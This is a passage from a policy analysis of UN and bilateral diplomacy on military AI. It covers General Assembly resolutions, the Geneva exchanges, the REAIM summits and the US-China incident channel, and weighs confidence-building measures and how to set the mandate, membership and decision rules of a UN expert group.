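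The Assembly also voted that day on a much more specific resolution, proposed by Mexico, on AI in nuclear command and control systems. It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations press account. Britain and France, which had not opposed the general resolution on military AI, voted against this one, along with Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States and three states without nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* called the resolution an important step and the opposition from nuclear-armed states dangerous.

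The Mexican text won 49 fewer votes than the Dutch and Korean one. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between support for talks and support for rules, because nuclear weapons are an unusually sensitive subject. Still, it is a reason not to read the 167 votes for resolution 80/58 as support for any particular measure, since those governments had agreed only to a meeting.

### Three days in Geneva

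That meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), and included both states and non-governmental organisations.

According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the resolution called for states to discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions, including "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps". UNODA would then send the First Committee a written factual summary. The agenda, published as UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), began with a two-hour session to give everyone a "shared baseline", in which officials introduced the resolution and went over the Secretary-General's report.

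The exchanges were hard to block because UN staff could write the factual summary without every delegation's consent. For the same reason, the summary is not politically binding, and a government that dislikes a point in it can say it never agreed to that point.

*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggested that the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum to unite the scattered talks on military AI. It expected the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make this difficult. The October vote gives some support to the hope for such a forum, since governments chose to keep talking, but a dialogue may only add to the number of initiatives.

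### Who wants which forum

Many states would like an open-ended working group, which would give every government a seat and, unlike the June exchanges, could have a mandate to agree on recommendations. This would appeal to countries that make little military AI themselves but will buy it or have neighbors that use it, because they would be unlikely to get one of the 25 or so places in an expert group.

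Russia prefers the Disarmament Commission and insists on consensus. The Commission, like a working group, admits every UN member, so the dispute is more about how much the talks can achieve than about who attends. The Commission divides its three weeks a year among several subjects. A working group would probably need consensus too, but it would discuss only military AI and have a deadline for its report.

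The Disarmament Commission, Russia's choice of forum, would be better suited to confidence-building measures than to a treaty. It has already agreed on such measures for outer space, and it had emerging technologies on its agenda from 2024 to 2026. Its main drawback is that it works slowly.

China supports a UN process, but in the First Committee it also promotes international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the full Assembly adopted China's resolution on the subject for the fourth time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a Xinhua news agency report, 万 and 曹 (2026) quote a foreign ministry spokesman who linked the resolution to the rapid development of AI and the widening gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned the abuse of export controls and a technological "iron curtain". In a group on military AI, China might therefore ask for easier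 access to technology in return for more openness. The United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China, would be unlikely to agree.

The United States voted against the June exchanges and then did not attend them. Its absence is a serious gap because other governments would most like to learn about the American and Chinese systems. It does not appear to oppose every exchange of information, since it suggested one itself in the CCW talks in September 2026. It seems to object to a General Assembly process that might grow into regulation. A narrow mandate might reduce that objection, but renaming the process probably would not.

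No government or author is publicly known to have proposed a group of governmental experts on confidence-building measures for military AI. States' current positions help explain why. Those that want a stronger process want to take part in it themselves, and the main opponents do not want the Assembly to create one at all. Such a group would need a sponsor willing to persuade supporters of a stronger process to accept a small membership.

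### The summits and the American declaration

Much of the diplomacy on military AI has taken place outside the UN, at summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. The same two governments are behind the General Assembly resolutions, so the UN texts are partly an attempt to take the summits' agenda to the whole UN membership. HCSS, a Dutch research centre that has served as the Global Commission's secretariat, considers the resolution a good example of two forums supporting each other.

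The summits bring military officers, companies and researchers together with diplomats. No participant can veto the resulting text, but governments choose whether to endorse it and are free to ignore it. The United States and China both endorsed the statement in The Hague. In Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a longer document, but China did not.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states present signed the recommendations, according to Ermert, in *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither the United States nor China signed. One modest recommendation was that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail.

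Thirty-five governments signed in A Coruña, two months after 167 voted for resolution 80/58 in New York. By signing, a government endorsed advice about its own armed forces, whereas a vote for the resolution committed it to little beyond letting a meeting take place. The number of signatures may therefore be the better guide to how many governments would join an information exchange at first.

The United States launched its own initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the summit in The Hague. More than 50 states endorsed it. They made non-binding commitments to review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems properly and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. They also agreed to keep discussing how to carry out these commitments.

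That work is now suspended. The most likely reason is the change of policy in Washington, which also explains the American votes at the UN. Puscas listed this kind of failure in 2022. The damage is greater when the state that drops a measure also runs it. The UN arms register continued without China because UN staff managed it.

### UNIDIR and technical advice

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, links the summits to the UN process. By its own account, it has advised all three host governments, organised regional consultations in 2025 and contributed expertise to the Global Commission. UN activity on military AI is growing. In October 2026, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported the launch of a UN effort to address fears that the technology could threaten humanity.

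UNIDIR's new centre could do useful preparatory work for an expert group or a dialogue. For example, it could compare national policies, or draft a reporting form and test it with a few willing governments. A research institute can run such a test without a mandate from the Assembly, but it cannot require governments to fill in the form afterwards.

### The UN's civilian bodies

The UN also has two newer AI bodies that deal with non-military uses. The General Assembly created them on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI's effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss policy.

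The division is less clear in practice, since the same model can summarise medical records and intelligence reports. The panel's findings on how AI systems fail could help a military group. But the panel has no mandate to study how armies use those systems, so a military group would need its own source of advice on questions such as how officers respond to a machine's recommendation.

UN member states have found it no easier to agree on civilian AI. In late November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), drawing on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. On either count, fewer than half of the states that took part supported the draft, but it passed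 because the Assembly's voting rules do not count abstentions.

The draft supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It leaves out military uses and includes a passage on protecting human rights throughout the life of AI systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The United States and the European Union objected, and Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, accused Western states of trying to obstruct the text. According to Коммерсантъ, he said its supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

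## What governments could tell each other about AI

After two years of debate on military AI, the General Assembly still has no list of things that governments will regularly tell one another. Researchers have drawn up several. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, has the most detailed one on military systems. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) compiled another from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Puscas's 2024 report for UNIDIR added ten ideas. At a closed workshop that May, delegates from selected states rated each idea from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and likely impact.

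The table lists the main measures roughly from the least to the most revealing.

| Measure | What a government would reveal | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | How it defines AI and its risks | Whether its own documents use the terms |
| Published policies | Its general rules for military AI | That the policy exists |
| Contact points | A name and a telephone number | That someone answers |
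| Testing and legal review practice | Which offices approve a system, and by what steps | Very little |
| Notice of incidents | That a system failed, and where | The place, the time and the visible behaviour |
| Notice of deployments or exercises | Where autonomous systems will operate | Whether they turn up as announced |
| Marking of autonomous vehicles | How much a vehicle does without people | The marking, but not whether it is true |
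| Human control over nuclear use | A limit on its most secret systems | Almost nothing |

### Terms, policies and contacts

Puscas suggested that technical experts meet to agree on definitions and standards for AI safety. In 2013, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) similarly decided to share lists of their national cybersecurity terms and work towards a common glossary.

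When the United States and China announced official AI talks in September 2026, the White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. If an official in another country were warned of a "super intelligence incident" involving a faulty drone, they might take the term in its older sense and think the incident involved a machine far more capable than people.

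Governments do not need to agree on definitions before they share information about AI. Delegates at the UNIDIR workshop pointed out that states had agreed on CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. An AI notice could likewise describe what a system did without saying which category it belongs to.

Publishing a policy is an easy next step. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy got the workshop's highest score for acceptability, 3.7, and 3.3 for impact. Puscas regards the defence AI strategies that many governments already have as an early form of CBM, but notes that they do not open a channel between adversaries or settle how to handle an accident. Horowitz and Scharre thought they could also help officials inside ministries, who can cite the published text when arguing for more testing. The US Defense Department, for example, adopted principles in 2020 that require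 its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Such principles quickly lose their value if the armed forces plainly ignore them.

Contact points reveal even less about weapons, but they require more of the officials who use them. Horowitz and Scharre wanted armed forces to have direct channels for asking about the behaviour of each other's autonomous vehicles in contested areas. In private, officers would feel less pressure to look tough. The UNIDIR delegates liked regular military talks about situations that could escalate, and rated them 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact.

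A well-kept contact list, such as the UN's cyber directory, does not guarantee that an officer will answer when a rival calls in a crisis. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues collected explanations from researchers. Some thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage, or feared that crisis calls would make provocative behaviour seem normal. Another suggested that Chinese officers want above all to avoid blame, including blame for bringing bad news to their superiors. If that is right, regular contact in quiet times may matter more than the telephone line, because it makes a call less unusual.

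### Testing and legal reviews

In a legal review, a government checks whether international law allows it to use a new weapon. The United States encourages other countries to carry out strict reviews but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. Horowitz and Scharre proposed the same approach to testing, in which armed forces would publish how they test AI systems without disclosing what the systems can do.

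Delegates rated sharing good testing practice 3.5 for acceptability, paying to train other countries' legal reviewers 3.3, and publishing how they conduct their own legal reviews 3.0. Puscas took the gap between the last two scores as a sign that states would rather help others carry out reviews than talk about their own. A group might therefore make more progress by starting with joint training, where officials would probably still learn a good deal about one another's procedures.

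### Incidents, deployments and markings

Horowitz and Scharre's most ambitious proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships, set up ways to announce naval movements and agreed to consult regularly. The new agreement would set rules for autonomous vehicles, especially at sea and in the air, and create a way to ask questions after an accident.

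The measure addresses doubt about intent. When a crewed ship opens fire, the other side assumes that somebody gave an order, but it can't assume this of an autonomous ship. Even when people are in charge, it can be hard to tell which part the humans played and which part the machine played. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Shoker and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected this, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship had judged the aircraft to be civilian but said nothing because he trusted the Aegis more than his own judgment.

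Agreements on incidents have a mixed record. Horowitz and Scharre consider the 1972 agreement a model because of its perceived success, but dangerous encounters between US and Chinese ships and aircraft continued after the two countries signed comparable agreements in 1998 and 2014. CBMs between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their disputed Himalayan border in 2020. However, both armies generally avoided using firearms, as they had agreed in 1996 and 2005, which probably limited the number of deaths.

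Under an incidents agreement, states could also give notice before they deploy autonomous systems in a disputed area, or declare some places off limits to them, such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes. A group could extend the notices to exercises, along the lines of the Stockholm rules. But the places that most need such rules are those that two states both claim, and a government may fear that giving notice or staying out would weaken its claim.

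A government could act alone by announcing how its autonomous vehicles will behave, for example that its ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy followed that rule, no autonomous ship would start a fight. But such rules last only while they suit the people who must follow them. In the First World War, submarine crews could not obey the old rules on stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the rules collapsed.

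Armed forces could also mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. That signal is believable because the opponent can see the missiles, but a marking can be false. A navy might label a remotely controlled boat autonomous so that it can blame a provocation on the software. Honest markings could mislead too, since many systems switch between modes and even trained operators have misunderstood how autonomous their own equipment was. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a marking people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as having none. These problems make marking one of the weaker ideas for a first agreement.

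### Human control over nuclear weapons

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed that nuclear-armed states agree to leave every launch decision to a person. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one called Perimeter.

A serious argument against the ban is that a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may be reassured by automatic retaliation, and may be tempted to strike early without it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that countries confident they could hit back after an attack have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. If so, the states with the most vulnerable arsenals would be the least willing to sign.

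Nobody could verify a promise to keep people in charge of weapons, but Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating would do little damage. A state that wants people in charge of its own weapons will want that whatever its rivals do. Most states would sign only if the promise already matched their practice, so it would change little at first. Its main value may be to make a later change of policy embarrassing.

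A promise that humans will make launch decisions does not limit the use of AI to inform those decisions. A president who orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles has still made the decision. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the United States and China to agree on red lines instead. Early warning would be an obvious subject for those red lines.

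The last item on Puscas's list, published in 2024, was a GGE on CBMs for AI. The delegates scored it lower than any other item, including the proposed exchanges, giving it 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact. Puscas attributed this partly to fear of duplicating other talks and to the burden on small delegations, and noted that the scores reflect one workshop, not the whole UN membership.

### An illustration: the stray patrol boat

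The following case and its deadlines are invented. Country A's navy sends an armed, uncrewed patrol boat along the edge of a strait. At 02:10 the boat loses its satellite signal and starts to miscalculate its position. By 02:40 it is in country B's territorial waters, and A's operators have lost contact and can't turn it round. Both countries have joined an incidents agreement like the one Horowitz and Scharre proposed.

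| Deadline | What A tells B | What B can check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes after A notices, by telephone | The boat belongs to A, has no crew and carries a machine gun. A did not order it into B's waters. Its last known position, course and speed | Position, course and speed by radar, and the absence of a crew by sight |
| In the same call | How the boat will react if a ship approaches, and how A plans to recover it | Whether the boat behaves as A described |
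| 24 hours, in writing | A timeline, the general type of fault ("navigation") and whether A has recalled similar boats | The timeline against B's own radar records, and whether similar boats are still at sea |
| 60 days, in writing | What A has changed to prevent a repeat | Whether it happens again |

A's duty officer calls B's naval operations centre, which is staffed around the clock, and A's foreign ministry informs B's. A tells no other government that night, but later sends a UN office a summary of a few lines to circulate to all members.

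A withholds the boat's software, the range of its sensors, the purpose of the patrol and the exact cause of the fault. If, for example, a cheap jammer on a fishing boat had blocked the satellite signal and A said so in the UN summary, any reader would know how to do the same to the rest of A's fleet.

B's commander probably most urgently needs to know how the boat will react to an approaching ship. If it is likely to shoot, B will keep its sailors away or sink it from a distance. Otherwise, B can tow it into port, where its engineers can take it apart and learn far more than A would put in a notice. A therefore has good reason to call early and offer to collect the boat.

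B can't confirm that A is telling the truth about its intent. A might have sent the boat to test how quickly B reacts. But a false explanation becomes less convincing each time A uses it. If A reports three navigation faults in a year and each stray boat passed the same naval base, B will stop believing the notices, including any true ones.

B might also spot the boat before A knows it is lost. The agreement should let B call and ask whether the boat is A's, and let A say yes without accepting legal responsibility. The cyber directory's rules similarly protect a government that receives a complaint.

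This is an easy case because the boat crossed a border and B could see it. If targeting software recommends striking a school and an officer rejects the recommendation, nobody outside the headquarters learns of it. Reports of near misses like this help industries such as aviation prevent accidents, but an army that sends one to a rival mainly reveals a weakness. Shoker and colleagues left open which events should count as incidents and what would persuade anyone to report them. A group could avoid much of this problem by starting with incidents that other countries will notice anyway, such as border crossings, collisions and uses of force that nobody ordered. A government that reports one of these discloses little, because the neighbour already knows that something happened and lacks only the explanation.

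### Why AI claims are hard to check

Outsiders cannot see when an army copies or replaces its software, so efforts to control AI have focused on hardware such as advanced chips. Shoker and colleagues doubted that controlling hardware would be enough to prevent misuse, because better algorithms and freely available models let people do more with the chips they have.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed rules about what an autonomous vehicle does, because other countries can watch its behaviour even though they can't read its code. For example, they could check whether autonomous boats keep 500 metres away from other ships without access to the software. This approach works for boats, aircraft and ground vehicles, but not for a program that ranks targets on a computer in a headquarters, where outsiders have nothing to watch. For such programs, governments would have to rely mostly on what other governments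 choose to report.

Parties to the treaty banning biological weapons have relied on voluntary reports about their laboratories, with discouraging results. UNIDIR specialists told Puscas that few governments send in the forms regularly. Some declare no major changes while their biotechnology industry advances rapidly, and others make honest mistakes because they lack time or their ministries don't coordinate. A reader who sees a form contradict public information can't tell a mistake from a lie, so a careless report may do more harm than none. The specialists also worried that the forms were falling behind the science, which is a reason to ask only a few questions and revise them often.

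Shoker and colleagues recommended system cards for individual systems. These short documents describe what a system is for, where it fails and how it performed in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. A card can help outsiders interpret an accident without giving them access to the system. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon used in combat. The description was controversial, partly because it was unclear what the drone had done and what its operators had done. A public card listing the drone's operating modes might have narrowed the disagreement, though it could not have established which mode the operators had used.

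Cards can also mislead, because they often describe a basic version of a model while people use an adjusted one, and because a government may want to exaggerate its systems to deter an enemy or play them down to avoid alarm. Shoker and colleagues therefore wanted states to back up the cards with joint red teaming. Allies could do this with real military systems. Rivals almost certainly would not, but their specialists could practise together on a civilian model and at least learn how the other side judges a failure.

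#### Civilian technology and private companies

Civilians and soldiers can use the same model, so owning it is not evidence of bad intentions. A commentary in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Some delegates at the UNIDIR workshop feared that talks on CBMs would exaggerate AI's dangers and neglect its benefits.

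Delegates at the workshop gave their highest score for impact, 3.6, to identifying the riskiest uses of AI and agreeing on principles for them. A group that took this approach might ask governments who can override the software in their air defences, without needing to ask which AI models they own. The proposal scored only 3.2 for acceptability, which Puscas suspected was because it implied a political commitment.

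Private companies, which build most of the leading models, hold many of the answers. Shoker and colleagues argued that companies can carry out some CBMs themselves, by publishing system cards or by sharing incident reports with one another at informal meetings. Commercial space operators set a precedent when they developed their own good practices to protect their investments, while governments were slow to carry out theirs. But once an army has installed a model on its own secure computers, the developer may know little about how soldiers use it, and so have little to report.

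#### When openness helps an attacker

A report of how an AI system fails also shows others how to make it fail. Other industries protect sensitive reports by removing names, encrypting data, limiting access or giving the reports to a trusted third party. Shoker and colleagues thought these methods could work for AI. They also suggested an international body to collect incident reports, similar to the emergency teams that handle cyber attacks. A UN office could do this, but only if governments trusted it with information they would rather not share.

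A government that explains how to test AI properly also risks helping its rivals build systems that fail less often and therefore fight better. Horowitz and Scharre thought each country would have to decide whether it was more worried about an enemy's AI working or failing. They suggested sharing general procedures and keeping technical methods secret.

Shoker and colleagues were more optimistic, because research on making models safe is largely separate from research on making them powerful, and AI companies often publish their safety research. This view is reasonable for chatbots, since a company can explain how it trained a model to refuse questions about bombs without making anyone else's model more capable. It is less convincing for weapons, because a drone that is better at telling a tank from a bus is less likely to hit civilians but also more effective at attacking tanks. Governments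 should find it easier to agree on exchanges that help both sides avoid accidents without making anyone's weapons more accurate, such as sharing procedures for recalling a lost vehicle.

### The US–China channel

The most important exchange on AI incidents is developing outside the UN. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest.

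Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached up to then. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how the channel was staffed, according to Asia Society. Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the governments held no official AI talks for more than two years. Unofficial talks continued, including a dialogue on AI in national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have led for seven years. Edelman, an American participant, described its setting in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual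 interest."

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

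Bessent added on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments also had not publicly settled which incidents would be serious enough to report. One analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the first meeting to spend its time defining basic terms, such as "frontier model".

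Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the main American spokesman on the channel, and his remarks concern advanced models more than weapons. A loss of control over a commercial model would seem to belong there. A stray naval drone might fall under the military memorandum, and a duty officer would need to know which of the two to use.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that none of the written statements from the talks included this. The two countries therefore have no agreed wording to hold each other to, and other governments have none to hold them to.

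The channel still weakens the argument that Washington and Beijing will not discuss AI incidents at all. Its main drawback for other governments is that it connects only those two capitals. If an American or Chinese drone strays into Philippine or Japanese waters, neither Manila nor Tokyo can use the channel to ask what happened.

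## Choosing the mandate, members and decision rule

A General Assembly group could design an exchange open to every government. But its sponsor would first have to draft a resolution of a page or two that settles about a dozen questions, and each answer would win some votes and lose others.

### Military AI or all AI

The easiest scope to defend is "artificial intelligence in the military domain", the phrase used in the Assembly's resolutions since 2024. Governments know the phrase, and 171 of them voted for the latest text in October 2026. It covers intelligence software and logistics as well as weapons. Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, gave a good reason for that breadth at a press conference the same month. According to ABC News, Geiss said AI has spread into early warning, reconnaissance and so many other areas that it is hard to tell at what point people lose control.

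A broader mandate would add civilian AI that affects security. Puscas took this approach in the 2024 report, which looks at AI in international peace and security generally. If a company's AI agent broke into a foreign electricity network, the victim might suspect the company's government, and a quick explanation from that government could help even though the incident wasn't military. But the UN's cyber forum could claim that such incidents fall under its own mandate, and the Second Committee already handles non-military AI. A broad mandate would also bring in the dispute over the UN's role in AI that divided that committee in November.

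The sponsor also has to decide whether the mandate should cover autonomous weapons. In 2024 the Assembly asked mainly about other military uses of AI, to avoid overlapping with the CCW talks in Geneva. An expert group with that focus might have to ignore a stray armed drone, the sort of incident for which a notice would be most useful. But the CCW group also has a claim to the subject, since its chair put confidence-building measures on the timetable in March 2023 and March 2024, according to Puscas.

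The Assembly dealt with a similar overlap in its 2010 mandate on space measures by including the words "without prejudice to". If its mandate used the same words, an AI group could work on notices about autonomous vehicles and leave the rules on using them to the Geneva talks.

### Study, recommend or elaborate

The main verb in a mandate tells the experts how far they may go.

| Mandate | Wording | Result |
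|---|---|---|
| Space expert group, resolution 65/68 (2010) | "to conduct a study" of transparency and confidence-building measures | Consensus list of measures in 2013 |
| Fissile material expert group, resolution 67/53 (2012) | Recommend aspects that "could contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty | Consensus report in 2015, but no treaty talks followed |
| Space expert group, resolution 72/250 (2017) | "make recommendations on substantial elements" of a binding instrument | No agreed report in 2019 |
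| Cyber working group, resolution 73/27 (2018) | "further develop the rules, norms and principles" of state behaviour | Consensus report in 2021, with the eleven norms unchanged |
| Cyber expert group, resolution 73/266 (2018) | "continue to study" possible cooperative measures | Consensus report in 2021, with guidance on the norms |
| Space working group, resolution 76/231 (2021) | "make recommendations on possible norms, rules and principles" | No report in 2023 |

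Almost any government can accept a study, so "study" is the safest verb for winning a vote. But it does not guarantee a report, since the cyber groups that failed to agree on one in 2005 and 2017 also had mandates to study. A group with no other task can also fulfil its mandate by summarising its own discussions, as the second group on nuclear disarmament verification mostly did.

A sponsor who wants a usable result could keep the mild verb "study" and specify what the experts should produce. For example, the Assembly could ask them to study measures for reporting incidents with military AI, and to attach a model notification form and rules for a contact list. Governments could then start using the form without another round of drafting.

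Naming the product would also save the group time. According to Klare, participants in the informal exchanges in June 2026 discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. A group with three or four weeks of meetings could easily spend the first week choosing among such options.

"Elaborate" is stronger because it suggests that the group will write an instrument. The CCW parties accepted it in November 2026 only as a weaker alternative to "negotiate". A sponsor who first proposed it for a new AI group would invite the same dispute.

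### Twenty-five seats

Recent expert groups have usually had up to 25 members. No rule reserves seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council, but if each holds one, a group of 25 has 20 seats left for the other 188 member states, or one for every 9.4 states. A group of 15 would have 10 left, or one for every 18.8 states.

The Assembly normally asks the Secretary-General to choose members "on the basis of equitable geographical distribution", but does not explain what counts as equitable. The 2019–21 cyber group, whose report (A/76/135) lists its members, had the following regional balance.

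| UN regional group | Member states | Seats in the cyber group | Seats in proportion to membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 4 | 7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 7 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 8 | 4 |

Western states had twice their proportional share of seats, while African states had a little over half of theirs. The permanent members' seats explain only part of this gap. Even excluding Britain, France and the United States, the Western group had one seat for every 5.2 states, compared with one for every 13.5 in Africa.

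The Secretary-General can choose only among states that apply, and rich countries may have been more likely to put forward specialists. But experience in earlier groups also counts in an application, which favours states that have already served. If all 20 seats changed hands every three years, it would take about 28 years for all 188 states to have a turn. In practice the same countries return, so some states would never have a turn.

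The sponsor of an AI group could set regional minimums in the mandate, such as six seats for African states. The Secretary-General might also look for states with wartime experience of AI systems. GCSP points to Gaza, Iran and Ukraine as the conflicts that have drawn attention to military AI, but Iran, Israel and Ukraine all lacked seats in the cyber group. A Ukrainian officer could probably tell the experts more about how drones fail under jamming than most diplomats. But seating that officer beside a Russian colleague would also bring the war into the group's discussions, and a consensus rule would let either of them block the report.

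A larger group would be more representative, but each added member could object to the text. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 members, according to the Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). A panel of that size is easier to manage than an equally large group of governmental experts, because scientists don't have to clear each paragraph with a foreign ministry.

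### Hearing the other 168 governments

The American-led resolution that created the sixth cyber expert group in 2018 answered complaints of exclusion with two kinds of consultation.

The Assembly told UNODA to hold talks before the group's sessions with regional organisations such as the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States, the OSCE and the ASEAN Regional Forum. It also required the chair to hold two informal two-day meetings, "open-ended so that all Member States can engage", and to pass those states' views on to the experts.

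Outsiders could therefore speak but had no vote on the draft. The regional meetings also left out Iran, Saudi Arabia and most Pacific island states, which belong to none of the five named organisations and had to rely on the chair's two meetings. An AI group would need to add at least the Arab League and the Pacific Islands Forum to its list.

The timing of such meetings matters more than their number. A consultation before the first session can only collect general opinions. If the chair held another after the experts had drafted a form, a small navy could point out that it has no operations centre open at night, in time for the experts to change the deadline.

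### The chair

The experts elect their own chair, who usually writes the drafts. A chair from a leading military power would have to work harder to convince rival states that a draft was fair, though Vasiliev, a Russian, brought the space group to agreement in 2013. A skilled chair helps but cannot guarantee agreement. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil chaired the space group that failed to agree in March 2019, and then the cyber group that reached agreement in May 2021.

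The Assembly can use the mandate to authorise a summary under the chair's own name. If the group then deadlocked in its last week, governments would still have a record of the measures that most experts supported. Some members would dislike this, because a summary with 22 supporters can look much like a report from the whole group. But it would preserve two years of technical work if a single member blocked consensus.

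### What consensus buys

Most recent disarmament groups decide by consensus, though other decision rules are possible. In 2018 the Assembly wrote consensus into the cyber working group's mandate, which describes the group as "acting on a consensus basis".

In August 2016, a working group on nuclear disarmament voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend talks on banning nuclear weapons. The group moved quickly, but none of the nuclear-armed states took part. The committee that wrote the UN cybercrime convention had to seek consensus first, and could decide by a two-thirds majority only after the chair reported that every effort to reach consensus had failed. In August 2024, delegates voted down several Iranian proposals to delete text, then adopted the whole convention without a vote.

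In a group of 25, a two-thirds majority would be 17 members, so blocking a report would take nine. This rule would end the single-country veto, but it would also let 17 governments outvote all five permanent members of the Security Council, which those five would be unlikely to accept.

The argument for consensus is that it could make the big military powers more willing to accept a new process. GCSP suggested in July 2026 that the United States and Russia might be more open to one if every outcome required consensus, because each could block a text that crossed its red lines.

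Russia's behaviour fits this. In a working paper for the June exchanges, it accepted the idea of a dialogue on military AI, provided it worked by consensus, included everyone and engaged all the big powers. GCSP expects Russia to join a new process, if only to block outcomes it dislikes.

The claim looks weak for the United States. The UN Disarmament Commission works by consensus, so the American delegation could have vetoed any recommendation on emerging technologies. Yet in 2026 it opposed even an agenda item on the subject, and the Commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods.

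American objections also extend well beyond military AI, and to matters other than AI. The United States and Paraguay alone voted against the 40-member scientific panel in February 2026. In October the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit small arms trade, which passed 178 to 1 after being adopted without a vote for four years, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

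However, the same administration joined the consensus on the cyber forum in 2025 and on autonomous weapons in 2026. This most likely means that the United States insists on consensus in any process it joins, but that consensus alone does not persuade it to join. GCSP itself thought the current administration would almost certainly not engage directly in any UN process on military AI.

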